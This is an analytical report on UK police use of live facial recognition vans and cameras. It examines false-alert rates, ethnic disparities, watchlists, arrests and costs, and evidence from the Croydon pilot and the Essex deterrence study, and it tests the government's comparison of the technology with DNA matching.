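In March 2026 some news outlets reported that Essex Police believed a software update had corrected the problem. In May the force said, more cautiously, that its supplier had "made advancements to reduce disparity" and was still working on others. No independent test of the updated version appears to have been published, so it is not known whether the gap has narrowed.

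The force did fix a separate fault after tracing three false alerts, which had occurred within a short time, to poor watchlist photographs. The software now rejects any picture in which the face is smaller than 100 pixels, according to Essex Police's revised procedure of April 2026. The procedure also requires quarterly reviews of the stops that follow alerts. The threshold should ordinarily be at or above the level "where no FRT System bias is detected", which depends on the quality of the testing, though an authorising officer may lower it if the intelligence justifies that.

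Essex kept its threshold at 55. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, had advised against going above 55, because the vans would miss more offenders, and against going below 50 except in exceptional circumstances. He thought 51 was possible, but that a gain of 1.7 percentage points in identifications might not justify a rise of 0.23 points in false alerts. That rise can only refer to NPL's test list of 180,000 faces. On a list of 1,800, a threshold of 51 would produce about one more false alert for every 43,000 passers-by and find 17 more of every 1,000 wanted people. Taylor's comparison therefore overstates how much 51 would increase false alerts in practice. The better reason for caution is that 51 is very close to 50, where NPL found significant differences between groups in false alerts.

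The May explanation says both studies show that the algorithm "performs at a high level", but does not mention that one of them found the system missed about half of the people on the watchlist. It also says neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge report's remark about the four alerts out of six, or with NPL's results at 50 and below.

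Essex Police also relies on its own records, which it says show no disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. The force cannot use these records to rebut the Cambridge finding, which is about people the system missed, because they cover only the people it picked out. Essex Police also does not normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot compare the people found with the people sought.

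The results since April have the same problem. By late July the force had carried out 22 more deployments without a false alert, according to a Corsight announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is good for passers-by, but it does not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, or who they were. Finding out would take another test with actors. The force's equality assessment lists a further review of fairness by Pete Fussey, who observed London's early trials, but the date is still "to be agreed". A joint policy of the Kent and Essex forces also provides for using the software in Kent.

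## Scans, alerts and arrests in police records

Between 6 January and 16 October 2026, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 4.6 million faces at 295 deployments and arrested 1,496 people. The cameras produced 2,878 alerts, of which the force classed 17 as false. That is one alert classed as false for every 273,000 faces scanned, and one arrest for about every 3,100. The totals come from adding up the entries for each deployment in the Metropolitan Police deployment log.

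The force's latest annual report covers the year to September 2025. The force told Statewatch that the next one would come out around October 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

### The figures each side cites

Ministers usually quote arrest figures. When she announced the 40 vans in the House of Commons, Mahmood said the Metropolitan Police had made 1,700 arrests "in just two years" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That count starts at the beginning of 2024, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Adding the arrests in the 2026 log brings the London total to roughly 3,200 by mid-October 2026.

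City AM's *Facial recognition vans rolled out across England in crime crackdown* gives an older figure of 580 arrests "in the past year", which accompanied the announcement of the first ten vans in August 2025. This figure probably covers an earlier twelve months, because the force's annual report gives 962 arrests for the year to September 2025. If "the past year" ran up to the announcement, the two periods would share all but a few weeks, and the force would have had to make nearly 400 arrests in those weeks. By comparison, it made 112 in the whole of January 2026.

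Critics more often quote the number of scans. The press explainer *How does live facial recognition work and how many UK police forces* (2026) reports that Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests. It also gives 1.7 million scans and 44 arrests for London in early 2026. Elworthy reports 56,000 scans in Peterborough. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that a British Transport Police trial scanned more than 500,000 faces without leading directly to an arrest.

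The table also includes Essex's results since its vans returned, from ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026), and London's 2025 figures, from the South East Londoner. A dash means no figure.

| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, two years to January 2026 | – | – | – | 1,700 | Parallel Parliament |
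| Metropolitan Police, "past year" as of August 2025 | – | – | – | 580 | City AM |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 | Jacques; BBC News |
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | 3.5 million | – | 12 | 1,010 | South East Londoner; Metropolitan Police |
| Metropolitan Police, early 2026 (press figure) | 1.7 million | – | – | 44 | *How does live facial recognition work and how many UK police forces* |
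| Metropolitan Police, January to April 2026 | 1,942,203 | 1,048 | 8 | 505 | Metropolitan Police |
| Metropolitan Police, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 4,646,590 | 2,878 | 17 | 1,496 | Metropolitan Police |
| Greater Manchester, 21 October 2025 to 22 August 2026 | 988,024 | 416 | 2 | 112 | Greater Manchester Police |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | – | – | 117 | *How does live facial recognition work and how many UK police forces* |
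| Essex, April to July 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 57 | ID Tech Wire |
| South Wales, January to March 2026 | 230,000 | 10 | – | 5 | *How does live facial recognition work and how many UK police forces* |
| Sussex, first eight deployments | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | – | Biometric Update |
| Cambridgeshire, Peterborough, May and June 2026 | 56,000 | – | – | – | Elworthy |
| British Transport Police, trial to September 2026 | Over 500,000 | – | 1 | 0 | Liang |

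### Forty-four arrests, or 444

The press figure of 44 arrests in London is too low by a factor of ten. The force's log shows that it passed 44 arrests on 16 January, at its tenth deployment of the year. By the end of April it had made 98 arrests at North End in Croydon alone, which is consistent with the 173 reported from the six-month pilot there.

The most likely explanation is a missing digit. The log showed 1,700,390 faces and 444 arrests at the end of 17 April. Statewatch repeated the lower figure in June. That figure makes the cameras look far less productive than they were, with 2.6 arrests per 100,000 faces instead of 26.

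The log also contains mistakes. Several dates are out of order, and the force recorded seven alerts at Bromley in September without classing any as true or false. The log gives the false alert rate for a deployment in Uxbridge as 0.00008%, but one false alert in 12,308 faces is 0.008%. These errors are much too small to explain the difference between 444 arrests and 44.

### Three rates from the same records

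Three simple divisions produce most of the percentages in this debate. For London in 2026 they are:

- false alerts per face scanned: 17 ÷ 4,646,590 = 0.0004%, or one in 273,000;
- false alerts per alert: 17 ÷ 2,878 = 0.6%, or one in 169;
- arrests per 100,000 faces: 1,496 ÷ 4,646,590 × 100,000 = 32.

The next table does the same for the other records where this is possible. For the railway trial, it uses the June figures from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By then, the cameras had scanned 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false.

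| Record | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | About 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% | 32 |
| Metropolitan Police, January to April 2026 | 1 in 243,000 | 0.8% | 26 |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | 1 in 273,000 | 0.6% | 32 |
| Greater Manchester | 1 in 494,000 | 0.5% | 11 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | – | – | 5 |
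| Essex, April to July 2026 | 0 in 353,000 | 0% | 16 |
| South Wales, early 2026 | – | – | 2 |
| Sussex | 0 in 180,000 | 0% | – |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% | 0 |
| Cricklewood, London, 3 August 2026 | 1 in 3,500 | 17% | 57 |

Police forces prefer to measure false alerts per face. The railway trial had a slightly lower rate than London's streets, but all of its alerts were false. A camera that never raised an alert would have a rate of zero, so a low rate is good for passers-by but doesn't show that a deployment is useful.

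In Cricklewood, north-west London, the van scanned 3,500 faces in just over three hours one afternoon and produced six alerts. Five were true and one was false, and officers arrested two people. How well the deployment appears to have performed depends on the denominator. 99.97% of faces passed without a false alert, but one alert in six was for the wrong person. Officers also made nearly twice as many arrests per face scanned as the London average.

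Cricklewood also has a false alert rate per face 78 times the London average, but that comes from a single false alert. The force recorded no false alerts at 279 of its 295 deployments. One day's rate will therefore nearly always be zero or very high, so only totals over many deployments are worth comparing.

Sussex Police called its results "100 percent" accurate, according to Biometric Update. None of its 61 alerts was wrong, but with so few alerts, the true share of false ones could still be as high as about 5%. Like all the rates in the table, the figure also doesn't count people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

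Some "true" alerts also rest on an officer's opinion. From January to April, the Metropolitan Police recorded 19 true alerts that it could not confirm, which it lists in a separate column. If all 19 were mistakes, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.8% to 2.6%, still far below the share in the London trials of 2016 to 2019.

### The trouble with counting faces

The count of faces, which the Metropolitan Police labels an estimate, is the least reliable number in these records, and two of the three rates depend on it. On 22 May 2026, the force's cameras on Wood Green High Road recorded 31,385 faces and 19 alerts in a little over six hours. On 16 September, on the same road, they recorded 4,324 faces and 15 alerts in under five hours. Arrests per 100,000 faces rose from 29 to 116, although the number of arrests fell from nine to five.

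The camera's position, the settings or the counting method may have changed, but the log does not record which. The count can also include the same person several times, as the Hatfield figures showed. The differences between forces in the table, such as 32 arrests per 100,000 faces in London and two in South Wales, are probably real, but smaller differences may only reflect how each force counts.

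### The ethnicity of people wrongly flagged

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged ten people, eight of whom were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to BBC News. The force says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the 80% figure "disturbing". The force answered that the figure came from a very small sample and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant".

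That answer depends on how many of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. In the 2021 census, about 13.5% of Londoners were Black. If the people at risk had matched London's population, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would be about one in 260,000. The chance would be about 1% if 40% of those at risk were Black, and about 5% if half were. The force's statement therefore holds only if roughly half or more of the people at risk were Black. This is a strong assumption, which the force did not state, though it is possible in some of the places where the vans go.

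The ten cases are enough to show that false alerts are not spread across London's ethnic groups in proportion to population. The sample is too small to measure the imbalance precisely, because the 95% confidence interval for the Black share runs from 44% to 97%. The cause is also unclear. The software could be worse at telling Black people apart, as the National Physical Laboratory found at lower thresholds, but the ethnic make-up of the crowd and the watchlist could produce the same pattern.

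If, for illustration, 30% of the three million faces belonged to Black people, the system would have wrongly flagged about one in 110,000 Black faces and one in a million other faces. That ninefold difference would be a serious inequality, even though the chance of a false alert on any one walk past a van was tiny for everybody.

The 2026 log does not include ethnicity. If the next annual report does, the 17 false alerts so far this year will nearly triple the number with published ethnicity data.

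### Where the vans go

The Metropolitan Police justified 280 of its 295 deployments in 2026 by calling the place a crime hotspot and the other 15 by the need to protect an event. Its log has a code for deployments based on specific intelligence about a wanted person's location, but the force did not use it for any of them, which seems inconsistent with the Home Office's 2025 assurance.

The South East Londoner reported that almost half of the force's deployments in 2025 were in wards with an above-average Black population. On its own, this is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because it needs to be compared with the share of all wards that are above the average or, better, the share of Londoners who use those wards. A few wards with very large Black populations pull up the average, so probably fewer than half of London's wards are above it.

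The force's annual report attributes demographic imbalances in alerts to its focus on hotspots, which it says often overlap with deprived areas. The South East Londoner objects that arrests from the cameras do not follow the distribution of offences across London. A close match is unlikely, because the cameras can lead to arrests only where a van parks and only of people already on a list.

Arrest rates vary widely by location. Three deployments in Brixton in 2026 scanned about 109,000 faces and led to 43 arrests, or 39 per 100,000 faces. Two in Richmond, one of London's wealthiest boroughs, scanned about 16,000 faces and led to none. In Westminster, with its crowds of tourists and office workers, 34 deployments in 2025 scanned over a million faces and led to 147 arrests, according to Biometric Update. That is fewer than 15 per 100,000 faces.

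Those results give the police a practical reason to return to Brixton, but that reason is partly circular. Watchlists consist mostly of custody images, so police will find more matches in areas where they have already arrested more people. On every return visit, they also scan many thousands of residents they are not looking for. Even with perfectly accurate software, people in those areas would pass the cameras more often than people in Richmond.

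Deployments at events can be more productive than those at hotspots. On the weekend of the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, eight deployments scanned about 293,000 faces and produced 221 alerts, one of them false, and 129 arrests, or 44 arrests per 100,000 faces. The entry for King's Cross on 16 May, which fits the date and place of the protest operation in Camden, shows three alerts and three arrests from 13,111 faces.

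### Who is on the watchlist

The make-up of the watchlist is a separate source of unequal impact. Police arrest Black people at a higher rate than White people, so a list made up mostly of custody images will tend to over-represent Black people. If police practice caused some of that difference in arrest rates, stops based on the watchlist will repeat it.

The National Physical Laboratory found that the list also affects who is wrongly flagged. A simple model shows how the crowd and the list combine. It assumes that the software works equally well on Black faces and all others, and that it only mistakes people for others in the same group. The percentages used for the crowd and the list are invented.

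| Black share of passers-by | Black share of watchlist | Expected Black share of false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 20% | 14% |
| 20% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 67% | 80% |

If c is the Black share of the crowd and w the Black share of the list, the expected Black share of false alerts is cw ÷ (cw + (1 − c)(1 − w)). The crowd and the list affect this result in the same way, so moving the van or changing the list can alter it. Software that treated both groups equally could produce eight Black people in ten false alerts, and would do so on average if, for example, about two-thirds of both the crowd and the list were Black. The force's explanation would be much easier to test if the ethnic make-up of the watchlists were published alongside that of the false alerts.

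### What follows an alert

In the year to September 2025, police in London made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts (46%). Big Brother Watch (2025) criticised the force because most people flagged were not arrested. The share has since risen to 52%. The remaining alerts were not necessarily mistakes, because some people are on the watchlist for officers to check on, and others get away.

In January 2026 the Metropolitan Police recorded 200 alerts, which led to 112 arrests, 23 other outcomes and 65 cases with no action. Only two of the 200 alerts were false, so the system had apparently identified the person correctly in at least 63 of the cases with no action. The log does not give the reasons officers took no action, but some of these people may have been complying with bail conditions or court orders when officers stopped them.

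In Greater Manchester only 27% of alerts led to an arrest, and a change in the watchlist may be one reason. The force used lists of about 3,000 faces at 14 deployments in late 2025, and lists of roughly 9,000 to 14,000 at the other 59.

| Greater Manchester | Lists of about 3,000 | Lists of 9,000 to 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 178,921 | 809,103 |
| Alerts per 100,000 faces | 24 | 46 |
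| Arrests per 100,000 faces | 11 | 11 |
| Share of alerts ending in arrest | 47% | 25% |
| Share ending in another outcome | 16% | 55% |

With the longer lists, alerts nearly doubled for the same number of faces, but arrests did not increase. The force recorded most of the extra alerts in its register as "Outcome Other". It has not explained whom it added to the lists, although people under court conditions would fit the pattern. The later deployments included an airport, football matches and a marathon, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, it is a reason to doubt that using longer lists automatically catches more wanted people.

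### Offences, charges and convictions

Each arrest adds one to the total, whether it is for rape or shoplifting. The 540 arrests that the Metropolitan Police announced for 2024 included both. The force confirmed in a reply to a freedom of information request that it does not record crime types in its deployment log, so the log cannot be used to separate arrests by offence.

The Metropolitan Police's announcements give a partial breakdown of its facial recognition arrests. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Of 1,035 arrests between the start of 2024 and July 2025, 93 were of registered sex offenders, according to the force's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition*. Breaches of conditions accounted for 21%, according to Biometric Update's *London police mark 1000 arrests through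 live facial recognition*. The categories can overlap, so they cannot be added together.

The same article reports that 773 of those arrests, about 75%, had led to a charge or caution. By October 2025 the force counted more than 1,000 charges or cautions from more than 1,400 arrests. Some of the rest may have been waiting for a decision, and others may have been charged before they went missing. The force does not appear to publish how many arrests end in conviction, so the total is not a count of offenders brought to justice.

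Individual cases show what the vans can achieve. The July 2025 announcement describes a 73-year-old man from Lewisham who received two years in prison for breaching a sexual offences prevention order and possessing an offensive weapon. It also describes a man linked to two robberies whom officers arrested at a deployment in Stratford after his release on bail. But a force chooses its best cases for an announcement, so these two cannot represent the other thousand cases.

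No force has published an estimate of how many of these people it would have found anyway. Someone who had evaded police for years might not have been caught without the van, while someone with a known address who had missed a court date the previous week might have been arrested within days anyway. Records of how long each person had been wanted and how often officers had already tried to find them would help distinguish these cases.

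Big Brother Watch says facial recognition accounted for just 0.15% of London's arrests, which looks too low. If 1,035 arrests were 0.15% of the total, London's police would have made about 690,000 arrests in roughly a year and a half. Mahmood told Parliament that police as a whole had made just over 750,000 in a year, and London has only about a seventh of the population of England and Wales. If its share of arrests is similar, the vans' 962 arrests were nearer 1% of the annual total. The campaigners would still be right that facial recognition accounts for a small share of arrests, because at least 98 in every 100 would have come from other kinds of policing.

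### Hours and pounds per arrest

The Metropolitan Police made one arrest every 35 minutes in Croydon, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. That rate is about twice the London average. The deployments in the log add up to about 560 hours of camera use from January to April 2026.

| Place | Camera time per arrest |
|---|---|
| North End, Croydon | 33 minutes |
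| The rest of London | 75 minutes |
| All London deployments | 66 minutes |
| Greater Manchester, October 2025 to August 2026 | About 3 hours |

Camera hours understate the police time used, because specialist officers and neighbourhood teams stay at each deployment throughout. The Metropolitan Police has refused to publish how many officers attend. For every ten officers present, an average arrest would take 11 officer-hours in London and about 30 in Greater Manchester. These figures exclude planning and travel before the cameras start, and the hours an officer spends with the arrested person in custody. However, officers at a deployment also patrol the street and deal with other incidents.

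The force has not disclosed its costs either, as Garbett complains. A day of the Holyhead immigration trial cost about £8,300. If a police deployment cost the same, each arrest would cost about £1,600 in London, where a deployment led to five arrests on average, about £3,200 in Essex since April 2026, and about £5,400 in Greater Manchester. On these rough estimates, which apparently leave out the officers who make the stops, the cost of an arrest depends heavily on where the van goes.

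Total costs are rarely published, but the British Transport Police trial cost £320,000, according to Liang, or about 64p for each face scanned. By late September, the trial had not led directly to any arrests.

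## The effect on crime and the comparison with DNA

Arrests can rise without any fall in crime, so the vans' effect on crime has to be measured separately. The two main findings differ. In Croydon, crime fell by 10.5% while the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition cameras on lampposts. In Essex, University of Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect from vans, according to Big Brother Watch. The Croydon figure has no published comparison area, and the Essex study may have been too small to detect a modest fall.

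The government also compares facial recognition with DNA matching. That comparison suits searches of stored images much better than it suits the vans.

### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to street furniture at the north and south ends of Croydon's high street. Operators watched the pictures remotely, and the cameras ran only when officers were on the street to respond. More than 470,000 people walked past. There was one false alert, and officers briefly stopped the person before letting them go.

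The Metropolitan Police published results twice, first in *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* and again when the pilot ended.

| | First three months | All six months |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 13 | 24 |
| Arrests | Over 100 | 173 |
| Camera time per arrest | 34 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Fall in crime | 12% | 10.5% |
| Area measured | Fairfield ward | "The area" |

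Over the six months, offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%, the largest reduction of any category. The Metropolitan Police compared the full six months with the same period a year earlier, but did not say what the earlier 12% fall was measured against. If both figures cover the same ward and use the same kind of comparison, and baseline crime was similar for each half of the pilot, the fall in the second three months was about 9%, so any effect did not grow as arrests accumulated.

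In January 2026 the Metropolitan Police promised an evaluation "in the coming months" and said it had no plans to extend the pilot. It does not appear to have published the evaluation by early December, but it has decided to expand. Its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* sets out plans for static cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, which officers could move as crime patterns change.

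### Why crime might have fallen anyway

Comparing the same months in two years accounts for seasonal effects, such as the crowds and thieves that Christmas shopping brings to Croydon every winter. Anything else that changed between the two years could still affect the result.

Crime may have been falling across London. Suppose, for illustration, that it fell by 6% in similar town centres without the cameras. Croydon's crime would then have been expected to fall to 94% of its earlier level. It fell to 89.5%, so the cameras could account for a fall of at most 4.8% (1 − 0.895 ÷ 0.94). Readers most need the real figure for similar places, but neither announcement includes it.

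The police chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. Places with unusually high crime in one year tend to have less the next, even if nobody does anything, because part of the peak was bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The cameras also came with officers, and extra patrols in hot spots reduce crime even without cameras. In a 2019 review of hot spots policing, Anthony Braga and colleagues found reductions in 62 of 78 tests. A fair test of the cameras would therefore compare the same number of officers on the same street with and without them. It would also check whether offenders had moved a few streets away.

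Chance can cause larger percentage changes in categories with fewer offences. If Croydon had 2,500 offences in the earlier six months, a fall of 10.5% would be too large to be explained by chance. But if 150 of those offences were linked to violence against women and girls, a fall of 21% would mean 32 fewer, and chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in 18. The force published percentages without the counts, so nobody outside the force can do this calculation with the real numbers.

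The cameras' short running time is a further problem for a simple deterrence explanation. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests took about 101 hours of camera time, or roughly 2% of the hours in six months. Even if those hours normally had twice the average amount of crime, and the cameras prevented every offence while they were running, total crime would have fallen by less than 5%. Most of a 10.5% fall would have to come from effects that lasted after the officers left.

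Such effects are possible because the cameras stayed on the lampposts between operations, and an offender could not easily tell whether they were on. The Spectator Australia says deterrence probably caused the fall, citing strong evidence that people offend less when they expect to be caught. That general point is sound, but it cannot establish that the cameras caused this particular fall.

Arrests could also have lasting effects by taking active offenders off the street. From a baseline of 2,500 offences, each of the 173 arrests would need to have prevented about 1.5 offences in the area before the pilot ended. That is believable for a prolific shoplifter, but less so for the woman arrested for missing a court date in a 2004 assault case, or for many of the 37 people arrested for breaching court-imposed conditions. Only 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place in Croydon,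 so some of the benefit would have gone to other areas.

Police were already using live facial recognition in Croydon before the pilot, so the pilot compares more facial recognition with less and could understate the effect of introducing the technology to a town that has never had it. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* calls Croydon one of the most targeted areas in London. Deployments there led to 249 arrests between the start of 2024 and January 2026. If that total includes the pilot's first hundred or so arrests, nearly 150 came before the pilot.

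### From lampposts to vans

The Home Office cites Croydon in support of facial recognition generally, and its November announcement then mentions the new vans. The software and watchlists work the same way in Croydon and in the vans, so Croydon is reasonable evidence that live facial recognition can lead to arrests. It is weaker evidence of how a van would affect crime.

Croydon averaged nearly one operation a week for six months, at the same two spots. Few towns will see a van that often. Peterborough, for instance, had two six-hour operations in May and June 2026. The Metropolitan Police also says static cameras cut the average time to locate a wanted person by more than half compared with vans. If so, the same number of hours with a van would produce fewer arrests.

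A van could still deter more people while it is there, because a marked police vehicle is harder to miss than a camera on a lamppost. But a force using its van to catch people may not want it to be noticed, and so may deter fewer of them. Essex Police warns in its procedure that too many signs may undermine a search for persistent offenders, whereas a deployment to protect an event may justify extra signs and leaflets to deter troublemakers.

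### The Cambridge study in Essex

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, the Cambridge researchers who tested the accuracy of the Essex vans, also looked at crime. According to Biometric Update, their report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, combines three studies from January to June 2025 on the system's accuracy, who appears on watchlists and whether deployments affect crime levels. Essex Police lists the version of 12 March 2026 among its technical documents.

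Big Brother Watch says the crime study found no noticeable impact during or after deployments. Its summary gives no estimate of the change, margin of error or description of the comparison. In May 2026, Essex Police published a long explanation of the research that discusses accuracy and thresholds but leaves out the crime study.

"No noticeable impact" can mean that the vans do nothing, or that the study covered too few offences to detect their effect. If a place normally has N offences over the period studied, chance alone moves the count up or down by about √N. A study therefore has at least an 80% chance of detecting a fall, at the usual 5% significance level, only if the fall, as a share of N, is roughly 2.8 ÷ √N or more.

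Essex ran 77 deployments between August 2024 and August 2025. At that rate, a six-month study would include about 37. The table uses an illustrative town centre with 60 offences a week, three of them during the hours when the van is there.

| Period studied, for 37 deployments | Offences normally expected | Smallest fall a study would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| While the van is there | 111 | 27% |
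| The next day | About 317 | 16% |
| The next week | 2,220 | 6% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the researchers know exactly how much crime to expect without a van. On these numbers, a study of the deployment hours alone would probably miss a fall as large as Croydon's, but a study of the following week would probably detect one that size. The Essex result is therefore stronger evidence against a large, lasting effect than against a small or brief one.

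Essex is also a weak test of what the technology could do elsewhere. Its vans led to about 1.5 arrests per deployment before the pause, compared with 7.2 per operation in Croydon, and the system found only about half of the listed people who walked past. Fewer arrests give offenders less to fear, so cameras could have reduced crime in Croydon even if vans did not in Essex.

The Essex result comes from outside researchers who set out to study deterrence, while the Croydon figure comes from the force that runs the cameras. Neither gives ministers good grounds for promising that a van will reduce crime in a new town. The Home Office could test this cheaply by choosing at random which towns get one of the 40 new vans first, then comparing crime there with crime in the towns still waiting, a comparison that Croydon lacks.

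### Where the DNA comparison comes from

When the Home Office opened its consultation in December 2025, Sarah Jones called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. In the House of Commons the following month, Mahmood compared live facial recognition with fingerprinting. By November 2026 she had also made the DNA comparison, in the Home Office announcement of new laws.

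Mahmood's November claim, like Jones's, is about facial recognition in general, but the results published with it, from Croydon and the Notting Hill Carnival, are from live cameras. The announcement includes no figures for retrospective searches. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, is referring specifically to live facial recognition when he calls it a "step change in the tradition of fingerprints and DNA", but he does not rank it.

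Taken literally, "since DNA matching" means more important than anything police have adopted since the 1980s, but not necessarily as important as DNA matching itself. Facial recognition must therefore be compared with mobile phone records, CCTV, computerised fingerprint searches and automatic number plate recognition (ANPR), a network of roadside cameras that check passing vehicles against lists of those the police are looking for. For the claim to be true, facial recognition would need to have caught more offenders who would otherwise have escaped, or more dangerous ones, than each of these.

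The government does not appear to have published any such ranking. ANPR would be particularly hard for the vans to outrank, because it does almost the same thing with number plates as the vans do with faces, and it reads tens of millions of plates a day.

Most listeners will probably take the claim to mean that facial recognition is in the same class as DNA, so the two are also worth comparing.

### Finding a name and finding a person

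Police often have to work out who committed a crime, find that person and then prove the case. DNA helps with identifying the offender and proving the case. A laboratory turns blood, saliva or skin cells from the scene into a DNA profile, and a search of the National DNA Database may produce the name of someone nobody had suspected. A facial recognition van helps only with finding people, because its watchlist contains only people police already have a reason to look for.

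| | DNA matching | Retrospective facial recognition | Live facial recognition from a van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police start with | A trace from a crime scene | A picture of an unknown person | A list of people they are looking for |
| A match gives them | A name | One or more possible names | The person, on the street |
| Use in court | Often central | Mainly a lead for investigators | Very little |

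A van could help police arrest a suspect they have already identified through DNA. If a burglar leaves blood on a window, police can use the DNA database to identify them, and a van might find them a year later, after they have moved house. The arrest would then count towards the van's total, although without the DNA police would have had no name to put on the watchlist.

DNA can also clear people, and the vans have no equivalent use. When it was first used in a criminal investigation, in Leicestershire in 1986, DNA showed that a teenager who had confessed to a murder was innocent. It later helped to convict the real killer, Colin Pitchfork.

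Facial recognition can pick a person out of a crowd, which DNA cannot. At the 2026 Carnival, police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or the rules on telling police their whereabouts. This use is closer to supervising known offenders than to solving crimes.

Fingerprints can both identify an unknown burglar from a mark on a window and confirm who somebody is in a custody suite. Police have tried to use faces in the same way since the 19th century, when some forces kept facial measurements as well as photographs. *Forensic Facial Comparison* recounts that they dropped the measurements in favour of fingerprints but kept the standard front and side photographs. Mahmood's comparison with fingerprinting fits a van's ability to check identities at a distance, but a van cannot identify an unknown offender from a mark left at a crime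 scene.

### A match as evidence

A match is most useful as evidence when few other people could have produced it. British forensic scientists typically put the chance that an unrelated person would match a full DNA profile at about one in a billion. The National DNA Database holds profiles from roughly six million people, so searching it with a full profile would produce a coincidental match about once in every 170 searches on average (one billion ÷ six million).

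Faces are much less distinctive than DNA. The National Physical Laboratory's results for the older software for searching stored images, at a threshold of 0.80, work out at about one false match per 6.6 million comparisons. At that rate, an average search of the 16.5 million records on the Police National Database would bring up about 2.5 people who merely look similar, though most faces would bring up none and some would bring up many more. The replacement software should do better, but a face match is still a very different kind of evidence from a DNA match.

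Supporters can reply that other forensic methods are fallible too. With high-quality pictures, facial recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic disciplines, according to *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025). But the pictures police have are often blurred, dark or taken from a bad angle. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited, after a retrospective search wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage.

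This weakness matters much less for the vans. An alert only has to lead officers to the right person, and they can confirm the identity with documents or fingerprints. If the case reaches court, it will normally rest on whatever evidence put the person on the watchlist. The vans are not meant to provide proof, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not providing it, but this is a reason not to compare them with DNA.

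### How many offenders each one catches

In the early 2020s, the official annual reports on the National DNA Database recorded roughly 20,000 matches a year between crime scenes and people. About two in three new crime-scene profiles matched somebody already on the database. Some matches don't lead to a conviction because the person had an innocent reason for leaving DNA at the scene.

London's live cameras led to 1,496 arrests between January and mid-October 2026, a rate of about 1,900 a year. The other forces add relatively few. For now, DNA produces around ten times as many matches as the cameras produce arrests, though a match and an arrest are different things.

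More vans could narrow the gap. For a fleet of 60 to make 20,000 arrests a year, each van would have to make about 333. That would take about 67 days of deployment a year at London's average of five arrests per deployment, or about 222 days at Greater Manchester's average of 1.5. Sending each van out 67 days a year is realistic, but 222 would be hard to manage, and most of the new vans will probably work in places more like Greater Manchester than London.

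Retrospective searches could already produce as many matches as DNA. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, or 300,000 a year, so one in 15 would have to identify somebody correctly to equal DNA's 20,000 matches. That seems achievable, but the Home Office has not published how many searches do.

Facial recognition accounts for only a small share of arrests, but critics who dismiss it for that reason would have to dismiss DNA too. Police in England and Wales record more than six million crimes a year, and 20,000 DNA matches amount to about a third of 1% of them. DNA earned its reputation because it helps to solve murders and rapes that might otherwise have gone unsolved.

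The vans' record on serious crime is less clear. A third of the first hundred or so arrests in the Croydon pilot were for violence against women and girls, including strangulation and sexual assault. Garbett argues that across London the cameras lead mainly to arrests for theft rather than violent crime. Both could be true. The force's deployment log does not record offence types, so it cannot be used to check.

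### What DNA databases do to crime

The largest difference between DNA and facial recognition is the quality of the research. *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (2017), by the economist Jennifer Doleac, compares people released shortly before and shortly after American states began taking samples from more groups of offenders. The two groups were much alike, except that the later one had to give a sample, so the comparison isolates the effect of being on the database, which Croydon's before-and-after figure cannot do.

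Doleac found that being on a DNA database made serious violent offenders 17% less likely to be convicted of a new crime within five years, and serious property offenders 6% less likely. She also found that larger databases reduced crime rates, at a lower cost than traditional measures such as longer sentences.

In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (2021), Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Doleac and Rasmus Landersø used a similar method to study a large expansion of Denmark's database in 2005. Adding people to the database reduced their reoffending in the following year by up to 42%.

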